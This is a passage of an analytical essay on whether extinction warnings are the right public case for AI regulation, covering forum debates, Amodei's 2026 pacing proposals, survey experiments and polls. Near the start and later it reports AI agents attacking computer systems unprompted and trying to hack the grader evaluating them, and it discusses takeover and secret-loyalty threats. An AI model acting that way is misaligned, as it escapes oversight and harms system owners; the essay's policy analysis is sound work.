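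These are good reasons to worry more about human takeovers, but the argument about alignment has become weaker since May 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being told to and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he reports similar but less severe incidents there and at other companies. The agents' motives were easy enough to understand, but an AI system can understand exactly what people want and still do something else.

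Other causes of the shift have little to do with which risk is greater. The upheaval on OpenAI's board drew attention to how much some people in the industry wanted power, though this should not have surprised anyone. American politics became more divided, so defending democracy felt more urgent. As more people without longtermist views joined the debate, emphasizing a danger they found plausible became useful. Hutchinson worried about simply deferring to the general mood.

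Two readers accepted that priorities had shifted but qualified the claim. One suggested that longtermists had changed their focus, but that some of those who cared most about extinction might also have stopped calling themselves longtermists, which would move the average view of those remaining further away from a focus on extinction. The other dated the shift to the past two years, but remembered the community as unusually focused on extinction just before that, and more interested in positive visions of the future a decade ago. Both points are plausible, and both make the shift weaker evidence about where effort should go.

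A reader also proposed that people had realized how much value humanity could lose even if it survived. Hutchinson replied that this argument had been around since the late 2010s, so it should not have changed the minds of people who already knew it then by much. People should change their minds in response to new information, such as evidence about how hard alignment is.

### The 2025 debate over extinction and better futures

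A year earlier, the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, held a week-long debate on almost exactly premise 4. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) asked users to rate how strongly they agreed or disagreed that, at the margin, reducing the chance of "our" extinction is better than increasing the value of futures in which we survive. "At the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two.

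The clearest result of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* was that participants disagreed about what they were voting on. A footnote defined the "our" in "our extinction" as Earth-originating intelligent life, so an AI that killed all humans but survived would not count as extinction. MacAskill pointed out that, under this definition, most AI safety work counted as improving the future. Someone who thought that stopping AI from killing everyone was the most important task in the world could therefore still have to vote against extinction work.

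Voters in *Discussion Thread* split over this. One disagreed with the claim because they thought most of the danger from AI came from outcomes in which some intelligence survives, but they still thought AI risk deserved the most attention. Another ignored the footnote, counted an AI takeover that killed everyone as extinction, and agreed fairly strongly. It is therefore hard to tell from the vote totals which work people would fund.

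Tremlett proposed counting a world run by unconscious AI as extinct and a world of morally valuable digital minds as having survived. One voter objected that people who disagreed about moral value would then disagree about what extinction was. The definition can greatly change estimates of the risk. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion, MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return for all intelligent life this century at roughly 1 to 5 percent. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90 percent without an enforced global moratorium. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, but much of the gap comes from Colbourn's view that AI successors probably wouldn't count as life or matter morally.

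Several people who agreed with the claim thought better futures might matter more, but saw no reliable way to bring them about. One added that plans for the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad today, so ours may look bad to our descendants, whereas most moral views favor keeping humanity in existence. This is a good reason to be modest about plans for the far future, but a weaker argument against trying to prevent a permanent dictatorship, because preventing one leaves later generations free to reject our plans.

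In the symposium, a participant named OscarD observed that preventing extinction has broader support than improving the far future. This should make extinction work easier, but it also means other people are more likely to do it. MacAskill thought the second effect was stronger. He expects governments to spend heavily on catastrophic risks as the dangers become clearer, because citizens want to stay alive, whereas hardly anyone wants to spend money on making sure distant star systems are put to good use.

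He supported this with the value that US agencies place on preventing a death, which implies that Americans would pay over a trillion dollars for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. Tremlett doubted that the figure applies to a risk this large, since agencies use it for much smaller decisions and the government would pay far more per person to free a few hostages. If governments don't spend what the figure suggests, extinction risk will stay neglected too.

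MacAskill also argued that nobody should assume a new field is hopeless. A decade earlier, he had been very skeptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover or engineered diseases, and dozens of organizations now work on them. This shows that skeptics can be wrong, but both of these fields grew, and people are less likely to remember fields that didn't. A growing field also isn't necessarily reducing the risk it works on.

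Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, suggested a more cynical view, which he called oversimplified. He described trying to change the long-term future as a kind of power grab by people with certain values. Many people compete for power, so such work isn't really neglected unless it shifts power only in the distant future, which few of them pay attention to. On this view, a campaign against a would-be dictator would face determined opposition now, so low spending on such campaigns would make another dollar seem more useful than it is.

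### Which measures reduce which risks

During the debate week, jackva objected in *jackva's quick takes* that few real measures predictably serve one of the two goals rather than the other, so settling the question would have little practical use. Publicly debating whether to trade one off against the other might also drive away potential allies. The table compares five measures by their likely effects.

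| Measure | Extinction and AI takeover | Lasting human tyranny | Disasters humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Makes AI systems less likely to seize power | Could give a dictator more dependable machines | Prevents some accidents |
| Defenses against pandemics | Reduce deaths from engineered diseases, but do little about other forms of takeover | Little effect | Reduce deaths from natural and engineered diseases |
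| Slowing AI development | Gives researchers more time to make systems safe | Gives legislatures time to act, unless one group controls the slowdown | Gives people time to fix weak points |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps expose failed safety tests | Helps expose secret loyalties and planned coups | Helps expose careless use |
| Limits on concentrated power | Stop one reckless group from deciding for everyone, but may leave more groups with dangerous systems | Make a coup harder | Depends on whether the groups can coordinate |

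jackva's objection is right about whistleblower protection and, for the most part, about slowing down, the two measures that Hutchinson also counts as useful against both dangers. Whistleblower protection will matter less as AI systems replace employees, since a company with few human workers has few potential whistleblowers.

Slowing AI development is useful only if people use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The public would have longer to decide how to use AI, which also matters for preventing tyranny.

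The objection is weaker for pandemic defenses. They do little to stop a coup, so a funder who cares most about concentrated power should usually spend money elsewhere, but there are reasons to fund them besides putting extinction first. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework Anthropic published in June 2026 that would combine government power to block dangerous models with investment in society's ability to withstand biological and cyberattacks. That investment would be worthwhile even if every attack were survivable.

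The two agendas conflict most over alignment and concentrated power, because machines that reliably obey their commander would also obey a commander planning a coup. Training military robots to refuse illegal orders would help with both dangers, provided the commander couldn't retrain them.

### When central control trades extinction for tyranny

Suppose ten companies are developing very powerful AI, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6 percent. A government could take over all development and run a single, more careful project with a 2 percent chance of causing extinction. But whoever ran that project might use it to establish a permanent dictatorship that destroyed 80 percent of the future's value.

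If the chance of such a dictatorship, given that humanity survives, is 5 percent, the single project has an expected loss of 5.9 percent of the future, which is clearly better than with the ten companies. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is 9.8 percent, slightly worse than with the ten companies. Someone who looked only at extinction would choose the single project in both cases, because its extinction risk is 2 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for the ten companies.

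The example simplifies the comparison by assuming that none of the ten companies could produce a dictator. Central control would look better if one of them could get far enough ahead to seize power, and worse if the people running the single project grew careless because they had no competitors. MacAskill and Assadi's world government raises the same problem on a larger scale.

Some arrangements fall between ten unsupervised companies and one government project. For example, an agency could have the power to stop dangerous training but not to build AI itself. It would have less opportunity to seize power than an agency that did both. But if it could block every developer except one, it could still choose who ends up with the most powerful systems.

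### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's plan for American law lies between these extremes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies building the most advanced models. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe the requirements. The table adds what each requirement might do about the two dangers.

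| Principle | Requirement | AI takeover and mass death | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess every new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and report serious incidents | Could reveal danger before release | Could reveal what a company does with its best systems |
| Testing | Agencies or licensed testers check for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and the government can block a model | Could stop a dangerous model | Gives officials a veto |
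| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the access that employees have | Makes bad results harder to hide | Makes secret loyalties harder to hide |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model must wait before it helps build its successors | Gives people time to study it | Makes it harder for one company to pull far ahead |
| Pacing | An agency blocks models that pass capability thresholds without matching safety improvements | Keeps safety closer to capability | Lets officials decide who may advance |

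The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. It would impose a wait that starts at 60 to 90 days and that an agency could extend. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

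Amodei's case for slowing down doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. In his September essay, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Humanity would survive that, so someone who gives extinction no special priority could still support most of his plan.

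Fear of tyranny is also part of why Amodei rejects a pause, since he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait set the Americans back a full 90 days, it would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. He hopes to make room for the delay by restricting China's access to chips and data centers. If that works, American companies will have room to be more careful, but if it fails, each extra month of caution makes it more likely that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first.

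Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that progressive lawmakers want a ban instead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, an online commentary, supports several of the plan's principles but questions how anyone would enforce them. A company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. Embedded evaluators have also received less access than companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

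According to Freedom Bunker, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would protect those companies from competition. Limiting the rules to the leading developers partly answers the second complaint, though a newcomer would face them as soon as it caught up.

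The complaint about officials is stronger, although "not at all" is unfair. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot block models through "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These measures would help protect against a careless or biased regulator, but they wouldn't do much to stop a president who wanted to block every model except one built by a loyal company. To prevent that, a law would need to let blocked companies appeal to independent courts and to put the government's own AI systems through the same tests, including a search for secret loyalties.

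## How people judge extinction and respond to warnings about it

A law that slows AI development needs public support, and premise 5 is that campaigners should seek it by warning of extinction. Psychologists and pollsters have collected some evidence on how people respond to such warnings and whether they see extinction as Parfit did.

### Whether most people share Parfit's judgment

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, and then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. This tested Parfit's guess that most people would think the first difference was greater.

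Schubert and colleagues used a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, instead of Parfit's 99 percent, to make recovery more plausible. As a result, the second gap contains a quarter as many deaths as the first, instead of one ninety-ninth. Anyone who counted only deaths would still judge the first gap larger in both versions.

Parfit was right about most people. In a British sample, only 23 percent of those who gave the expected ranking thought the second gap was greater. Other participants were randomly assigned to read altered versions of the outcomes. Schubert and colleagues also repeated the study with Americans, Oxford students and people whose top cause was reducing existential risk. The table gives this percentage for each group.

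| Version | British | American | Oxford students | People working to reduce existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The catastrophes kill zebras, not people | 44% | 35% | | |
| The catastrophes make people sterile but kill nobody | 47% | 29% | | |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | | |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

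Schubert and colleagues offer two explanations. People feel strongly for the victims, so they focus on the immediate deaths, and by that measure near-extinction is almost as bad as extinction. People also overlook the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. The zebra version supports the first explanation, since people presumably feel less for zebras and think more about the species. The sterility version supports it less, because the American increase from 19 to 29 percent could be due to chance.

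Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they reflected carefully. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to choose the second gap. But half of the British participants and about 60 percent of the Americans still chose the first gap after reading a reminder about the future, so forgetting about it doesn't seem to explain their choice. Some of them may hold something like the equivalence view, or doubt that the survivors would recover.

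Others may not expect the future to be very good. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, the average participant expected a future only slightly better than the present, and participants who expected better futures tended to think extinction was worse. The version with an excellent future told people there would be no more war, crime or depression. A campaigner can't promise a future like that, and Parfit only hoped for one.

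Only 28 people who work on existential risk answered the question about the plain version, and Schubert and colleagues recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. Still, the difference between 86 percent and around 20 percent is far too large to be due to chance. People who argue for preventing extinction are likely to misjudge how obvious Parfit's reason is to their audience.

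### How likely extinction would have to be

People can want to prevent extinction without agreeing with Parfit about the second gap. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024 for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In both countries, about 70 percent said extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad.

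In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when Coleman and colleagues asked other Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. People's agreement with a statement about extinction therefore doesn't show how much they would give up to prevent it.

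The low ranking isn't because people think extinction is nearly impossible. Among Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent, but the median likelihood required to make it the top priority was 30 percent. In China, the corresponding figures were 15 and 40 percent. The samples were small (185 American and 143 Chinese participants), and the differences between the countries could be due to chance. In both countries, though, most participants required a higher likelihood than they estimated.

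Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower the required likelihood in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. One group first said how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people would have to be to become society's top priority. Both groups then answered the same question about extinction. The city question was meant to make people notice how much larger a disaster extinction would be. The median required likelihood for extinction was 9.5 percent in the group that considered the city first, compared with 20 percent in the other.

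Yet the two groups' priorities were almost identical. Participants rated how they would divide limited resources between extinction risks and five ordinary issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favor the ordinary issue) to +3 (strongly favor preventing extinction). The group that had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the other group averaged 0.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

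Even a required likelihood of 9.5 percent is very high if people are counting lives. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. Going only by expected deaths, someone who would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain should do the same for extinction at a probability of one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percent. Leaving out future generations therefore can't fully explain the high thresholds, because people don't seem to be multiplying even the present population by the risk. This may be partly because they doubt that governments could do much about extinction, which would be a sensible reason to demand a higher probability.

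Another experiment, with 568 Americans, tested whether learning this kind of multiplication would change people's priorities. Some of them took a 10- to 15-minute course on expected value, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most passed the practice questions, and Coleman and colleagues told them to use the method in the rest of the survey. Their median required likelihood was 20 percent, compared with 22 percent for people who hadn't taken the course, and their priorities were again the same. But the course lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent, so more of them thought extinction was too unlikely to come first.

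Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed, though they can't rule out that participants failed to apply the lesson to extinction or already reasoned in roughly this way. There is some reason to doubt that the priorities are fixed, because people who received no intervention averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, only two months later, using the same scale for the same five issues. Something about the samples or the questionnaires made a much bigger difference than either intervention.

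Both experiments took place in early 2023 and concerned extinction from any cause. They show that a short lesson about the size of the stakes does little to change priorities, but not how people would respond to evidence that a particular danger was close.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries

Critics say extinction warnings distract the public and policymakers from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. They published their hypotheses in advance.

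Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large the impact would be.

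The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms too.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which the same kind of headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least in the minutes after reading them.

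Participants in the third experiment also rated the impact of existential outcomes about as high as that of present harms. Few of them can have thought that a threat to humanity's existence would matter no more than misinformation. A ten-point scale probably leaves too little room above "very significant" to express a difference as large as the one Parfit had in mind.

The experiments can't settle whether extinction warnings distract policymakers from present harms. Survey respondents can rate two dangers nine out of ten without choosing between them, but a legislative committee that spends a month on extinction can't spend the same month on deepfakes, and editors have limited space on the front page. A test would have to track hearings, bills and news coverage about present harms after a prominent warning. Surveying officials is easier, and *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance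 of AI* (2025) did so in two waves in 2022 and 2023, but officials' opinions don't show which issues they had no time for.

### How extinction compares with other messages

Even if extinction warnings don't distract people, other messages might persuade them better, though there is little evidence on this. The most direct comparison is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants repeatedly saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition.

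Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to catastrophic misuse, had modest appeal, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test forced people to choose between messages, so the least popular of four might still have persuaded them if they had seen it alone. It recorded what people thought would make them act, not whether they acted. It also used only three messages per subject, so one poorly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy groups and argue for campaigning on everyday harms, but the result went clearly against existential risk, and nobody has published a comparison of similar size with the opposite result.

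They explain the result partly by saying that people avoid thinking about death and find an AI takeover too remote from their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. They also raise a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion despite its subject. They reply that many viewers had lived through the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. That is plausible, but it suggests that remoteness is the main problem, because if people turned away from any message about mass death, the film should have failed too.

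Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday harms will also reduce catastrophic risk. Anger over teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, for example, might lead to compulsory safety tests and independent audits, which governments could later extend to more dangerous systems. But they concede that it might lead only to age limits for chatbots. These would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so a more popular message could still be a worse choice for someone whose main aim is to prevent one.

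A long conversation may be more persuasive than a slogan. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares gave a short talk, and Kestin then questioned him and raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

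This shows that some people will change their minds about the risk within an hour, but it is weak evidence about the wider public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and there was no control group. The survey question also combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers don't show which outcome people had come to fear more.

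There is a little evidence about which arguments for AI risk persuade people most. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the arguments that raised people's estimates of the risk most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as change happening too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents did less well, and the appeal to expert opinion did worst, which is a problem for campaigners who rely on lists of famous signatories.

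The one-sentence statement of May 2023 was an appeal of that kind, and it compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll two months later, cited by Kestin and Soares, 70 percent of American voters agreed with it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that the comparison may have put some people off, either because they cared more about the other dangers or because they found the comparison far-fetched. Some of these people might still support action on AI, so even disagreement with an extinction message doesn't reliably show what someone wants governments to do.

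To find out whether extinction is the best message, researchers would need to show each of several large random groups a different warning, about extinction, loss of control, misuse or unemployment, and then measure support for the same law several weeks later. Each study so far has done only part of this.

### What Americans thought in late 2026

In September 2026, current and former Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Polls from the following weeks show widespread fear, though how much depends on the question asked.

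| Question | Answer | Share of US adults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | Quinnipiac, September |
| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% | Politico, September |
| How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | High | 33% | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October |
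| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain | 17% | Politico, September |

The questions in the table are shortened. The first figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Politico figures from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and the October figure from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The figures are compatible, since someone can be somewhat concerned about a danger they consider unlikely. But a campaigner who quotes only the 73 percent will give the impression that far more people expect extinction than actually do.

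Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five random-sample surveys. All five found more people negative about AI than positive, though the size of the negative majority or plurality depended on the wording. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

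The September warnings seem to have had little effect on people's general opinion of AI. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September, 53 percent did. This suggests that most of the hostility predated the warnings. People already had plenty of other reasons for it in March, when 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The question was only about daily life, so the warnings may still have affected fear of extinction.

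Americans also tend to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI systems with goals of their own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. In the October poll, 62 percent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, while 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction. Such dependence need not be permanent, but it is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a robot uprising.

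Belief in the danger may also be dividing along party lines. In October, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the Politico poll a month earlier, supporters of the two parties were equally likely to say that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but the questions were too different to show a trend. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". If Republicans come to see preventing extinction as a Democratic cause, further warnings could harden their opposition.

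### What a speaker can expect an audience to take away

A warning about extinction can make people more concerned without conveying why Parfit thought extinction was so much worse than near-extinction. Often this doesn't matter, because fear for one's own family is reason enough to support safety rules. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

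Parfit's reason does matter when people must choose which disaster to guard against. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programs. The first cuts the chance of a disaster that would kill 80 percent of people by two percentage points, and the second cuts the chance of extinction by one point. With 8 billion people alive, the first saves 128 million lives in expectation and the second saves 80 million. Someone who agrees with Parfit and expects survivors to recover would choose the second program for the sake of future generations. Most of the people Schubert and colleagues questioned would probably choose the first. A speaker who frightened them with a warning about extinction could not assume they supported the second.

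To persuade them, the speaker would have to argue that the future will probably be good. With AI, the speaker would also have to explain why a civilization run by AI systems would not be an adequate replacement. These arguments are harder to explain and easier to dispute than the claim that everyone in the room might die.

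## Extinction in policy statements and laws

Campaigners also have to persuade lawmakers, which gives another way to test premise 5. If extinction were the best public case for action on AI, it should appear in the laws, or at least in the arguments for them. So far it has appeared mostly in open letters and speeches.

### The statement of May 2023

The best-known example is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. Its signers agreed that reducing the chance of AI causing human extinction should be "a global priority", like work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

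The organizers named extinction because they thought people found it hard to talk about. A short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a brief statement might help. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. The forum post *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme.

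These reasons concern what people feel able to say in public. None of them is Parfit's, and someone who held the equivalence view could have signed without hesitation.

The statement met its organizers' own standard for success. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament. Two months later, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. In their joint declaration, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention extinction.

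The sentence is short enough for people with very different views to sign. It gives no probability or date, proposes no measures, and doesn't specify whether the danger comes from AI systems with their own goals or from people misusing them. It calls preventing extinction *a* priority, which is much weaker than Krueger's claim that it should override all other priorities.

The sentence is so short that it is easy to read more into it than it says. The center's own headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the sentence calls only for governments to treat both as priorities. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) describes the statement as a warning by company chiefs that the risk of extinction is on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, and uses it to support a call to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. The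 chiefs had not signed any such call, and they kept trying to build superintelligence.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is also odd if Parfit was right that extinction would be much worse than a disaster that killed almost everyone. Most people who study those two dangers expect humanity to survive them, so someone who shared Parfit's view would not naturally list extinction beside them.

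### Whether extinction language distorts policy

Critics objected within weeks. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that talk of AI doomsday draws attention away from harms like biased algorithms and surveillance. That November, US Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for the summit, made a similar point when she asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

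Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this effect on the public, and the laws passed since 2023 give a little evidence about whether it occurred among legislators. The main AI measure that the US Congress passed in the two years after the statement was the Take It Down Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. That year, California passed one law on catastrophic risks and another on companion chatbots within weeks of each other. There is no sign that extinction dominated the legislative agenda, though legislators might have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned it.

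#### What happens if nobody dies

Warnings of extinction could also lose credibility each year that extinction doesn't happen. The release of GPT-2, an early language model, is a mild precedent. OpenAI held back the full version in February 2019 for fear that people would misuse it, then released it nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Skeptics have cited the episode as a false alarm ever since.

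How much credibility a warning should lose depends on what the speaker claimed. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports two of the warnings Anthropic researchers gave in September. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Jacob Coxon, who had just left the company, warned that people building advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by 2030.

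Suppose a listener thinks the risk over the next decade is equally likely to be 10 percent or zero. If the decade passes safely, the listener should still give the 10 percent estimate a 47 percent chance of being right. A safe decade would disprove a prediction of certain death within that time, but it would be poor evidence against Hubinger's view. Many listeners, however, will remember only that someone said AI would kill everyone and it didn't. A speaker who puts the risk at 10 percent will probably look foolish to them, and so has reason to state that estimate carefully.

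A defender can add that the same problem arises for any warning people act on. If governments slow AI down and nothing terrible happens, nobody will be able to tell whether the slowdown prevented a disaster or was unnecessary.

#### Whether it helps the companies

Another complaint is that talk of extinction advertises AI products. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) argues that when chief executives call their systems a threat to civilization, customers conclude that the systems must be powerful enough to transform a business. The article is less credible because it describes current AI as enormous "if-then" trees and says autonomous agents are decades away. Agents are already in wide use, and some have broken into computer systems without being told to.

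The advertising theory fits the 2023 statement better than it fits the support for a later bill. The statement is a single sentence that proposes no measures, so signing it puts no burden on a company. The next year, OpenAI and Google both opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm, although the head of OpenAI and the head of Google's AI laboratory had signed the statement. But employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a 2026 bill that would ban what their employers are trying to build, which is hard to explain as advertising.

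The *Nature* editorial makes a better version of the complaint, which is that extinction talk lets a small group of executives and engineers dominate the discussion of regulation. If the danger is an exotic future technology, the people building it look like the only experts. Including more people in the discussion and judging companies by which binding rules they support would remedy this without requiring anyone to stop mentioning extinction.

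#### What the word hides

The complaint that "extinction" hides other losses fits best with the objections to premises 2 and 3. In the 2023 press release, Hendrycks listed disempowerment as an immediate risk, alongside misinformation and malicious use, and set it apart from the threat future AI could pose to human existence. He may have meant disempowerment in an everyday sense, but a reader would hardly guess from this that a permanent loss of control might be nearly as bad as extinction.

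Later campaigns have partly corrected this. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its preamble lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment first, then losses of freedom and control, and possible extinction last. The longer list is more accurate and gives people who doubt that AI would kill everyone several other reasons to sign, but it is harder to remember.

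### Probabilities nobody can check

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more technical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that governments must set priorities even though evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to be useful, and they give alien invasion as an example of a risk that governments mostly set aside.

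A forecaster can estimate a probability from similar past events, as insurers do for car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Neither method works for extinction by AI, because it has never happened and there is no agreed theory of it. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing that judgment as a number makes a guess look like a measurement.

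A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Forecasting contests commonly score people by the square of the difference between their forecast and what happened. Under that rule, giving a 1 percent chance to events that really have a 0.1 percent chance worsens a forecaster's score by an average of only 0.00008 points per question, compared with giving the true chance. Giving 60 percent to events with a 50 percent chance worsens it by 0.01, over a hundred times as much. A forecaster can therefore overestimate every rare disaster tenfold and still rank near the top, but a tenfold error could change what a government should do.

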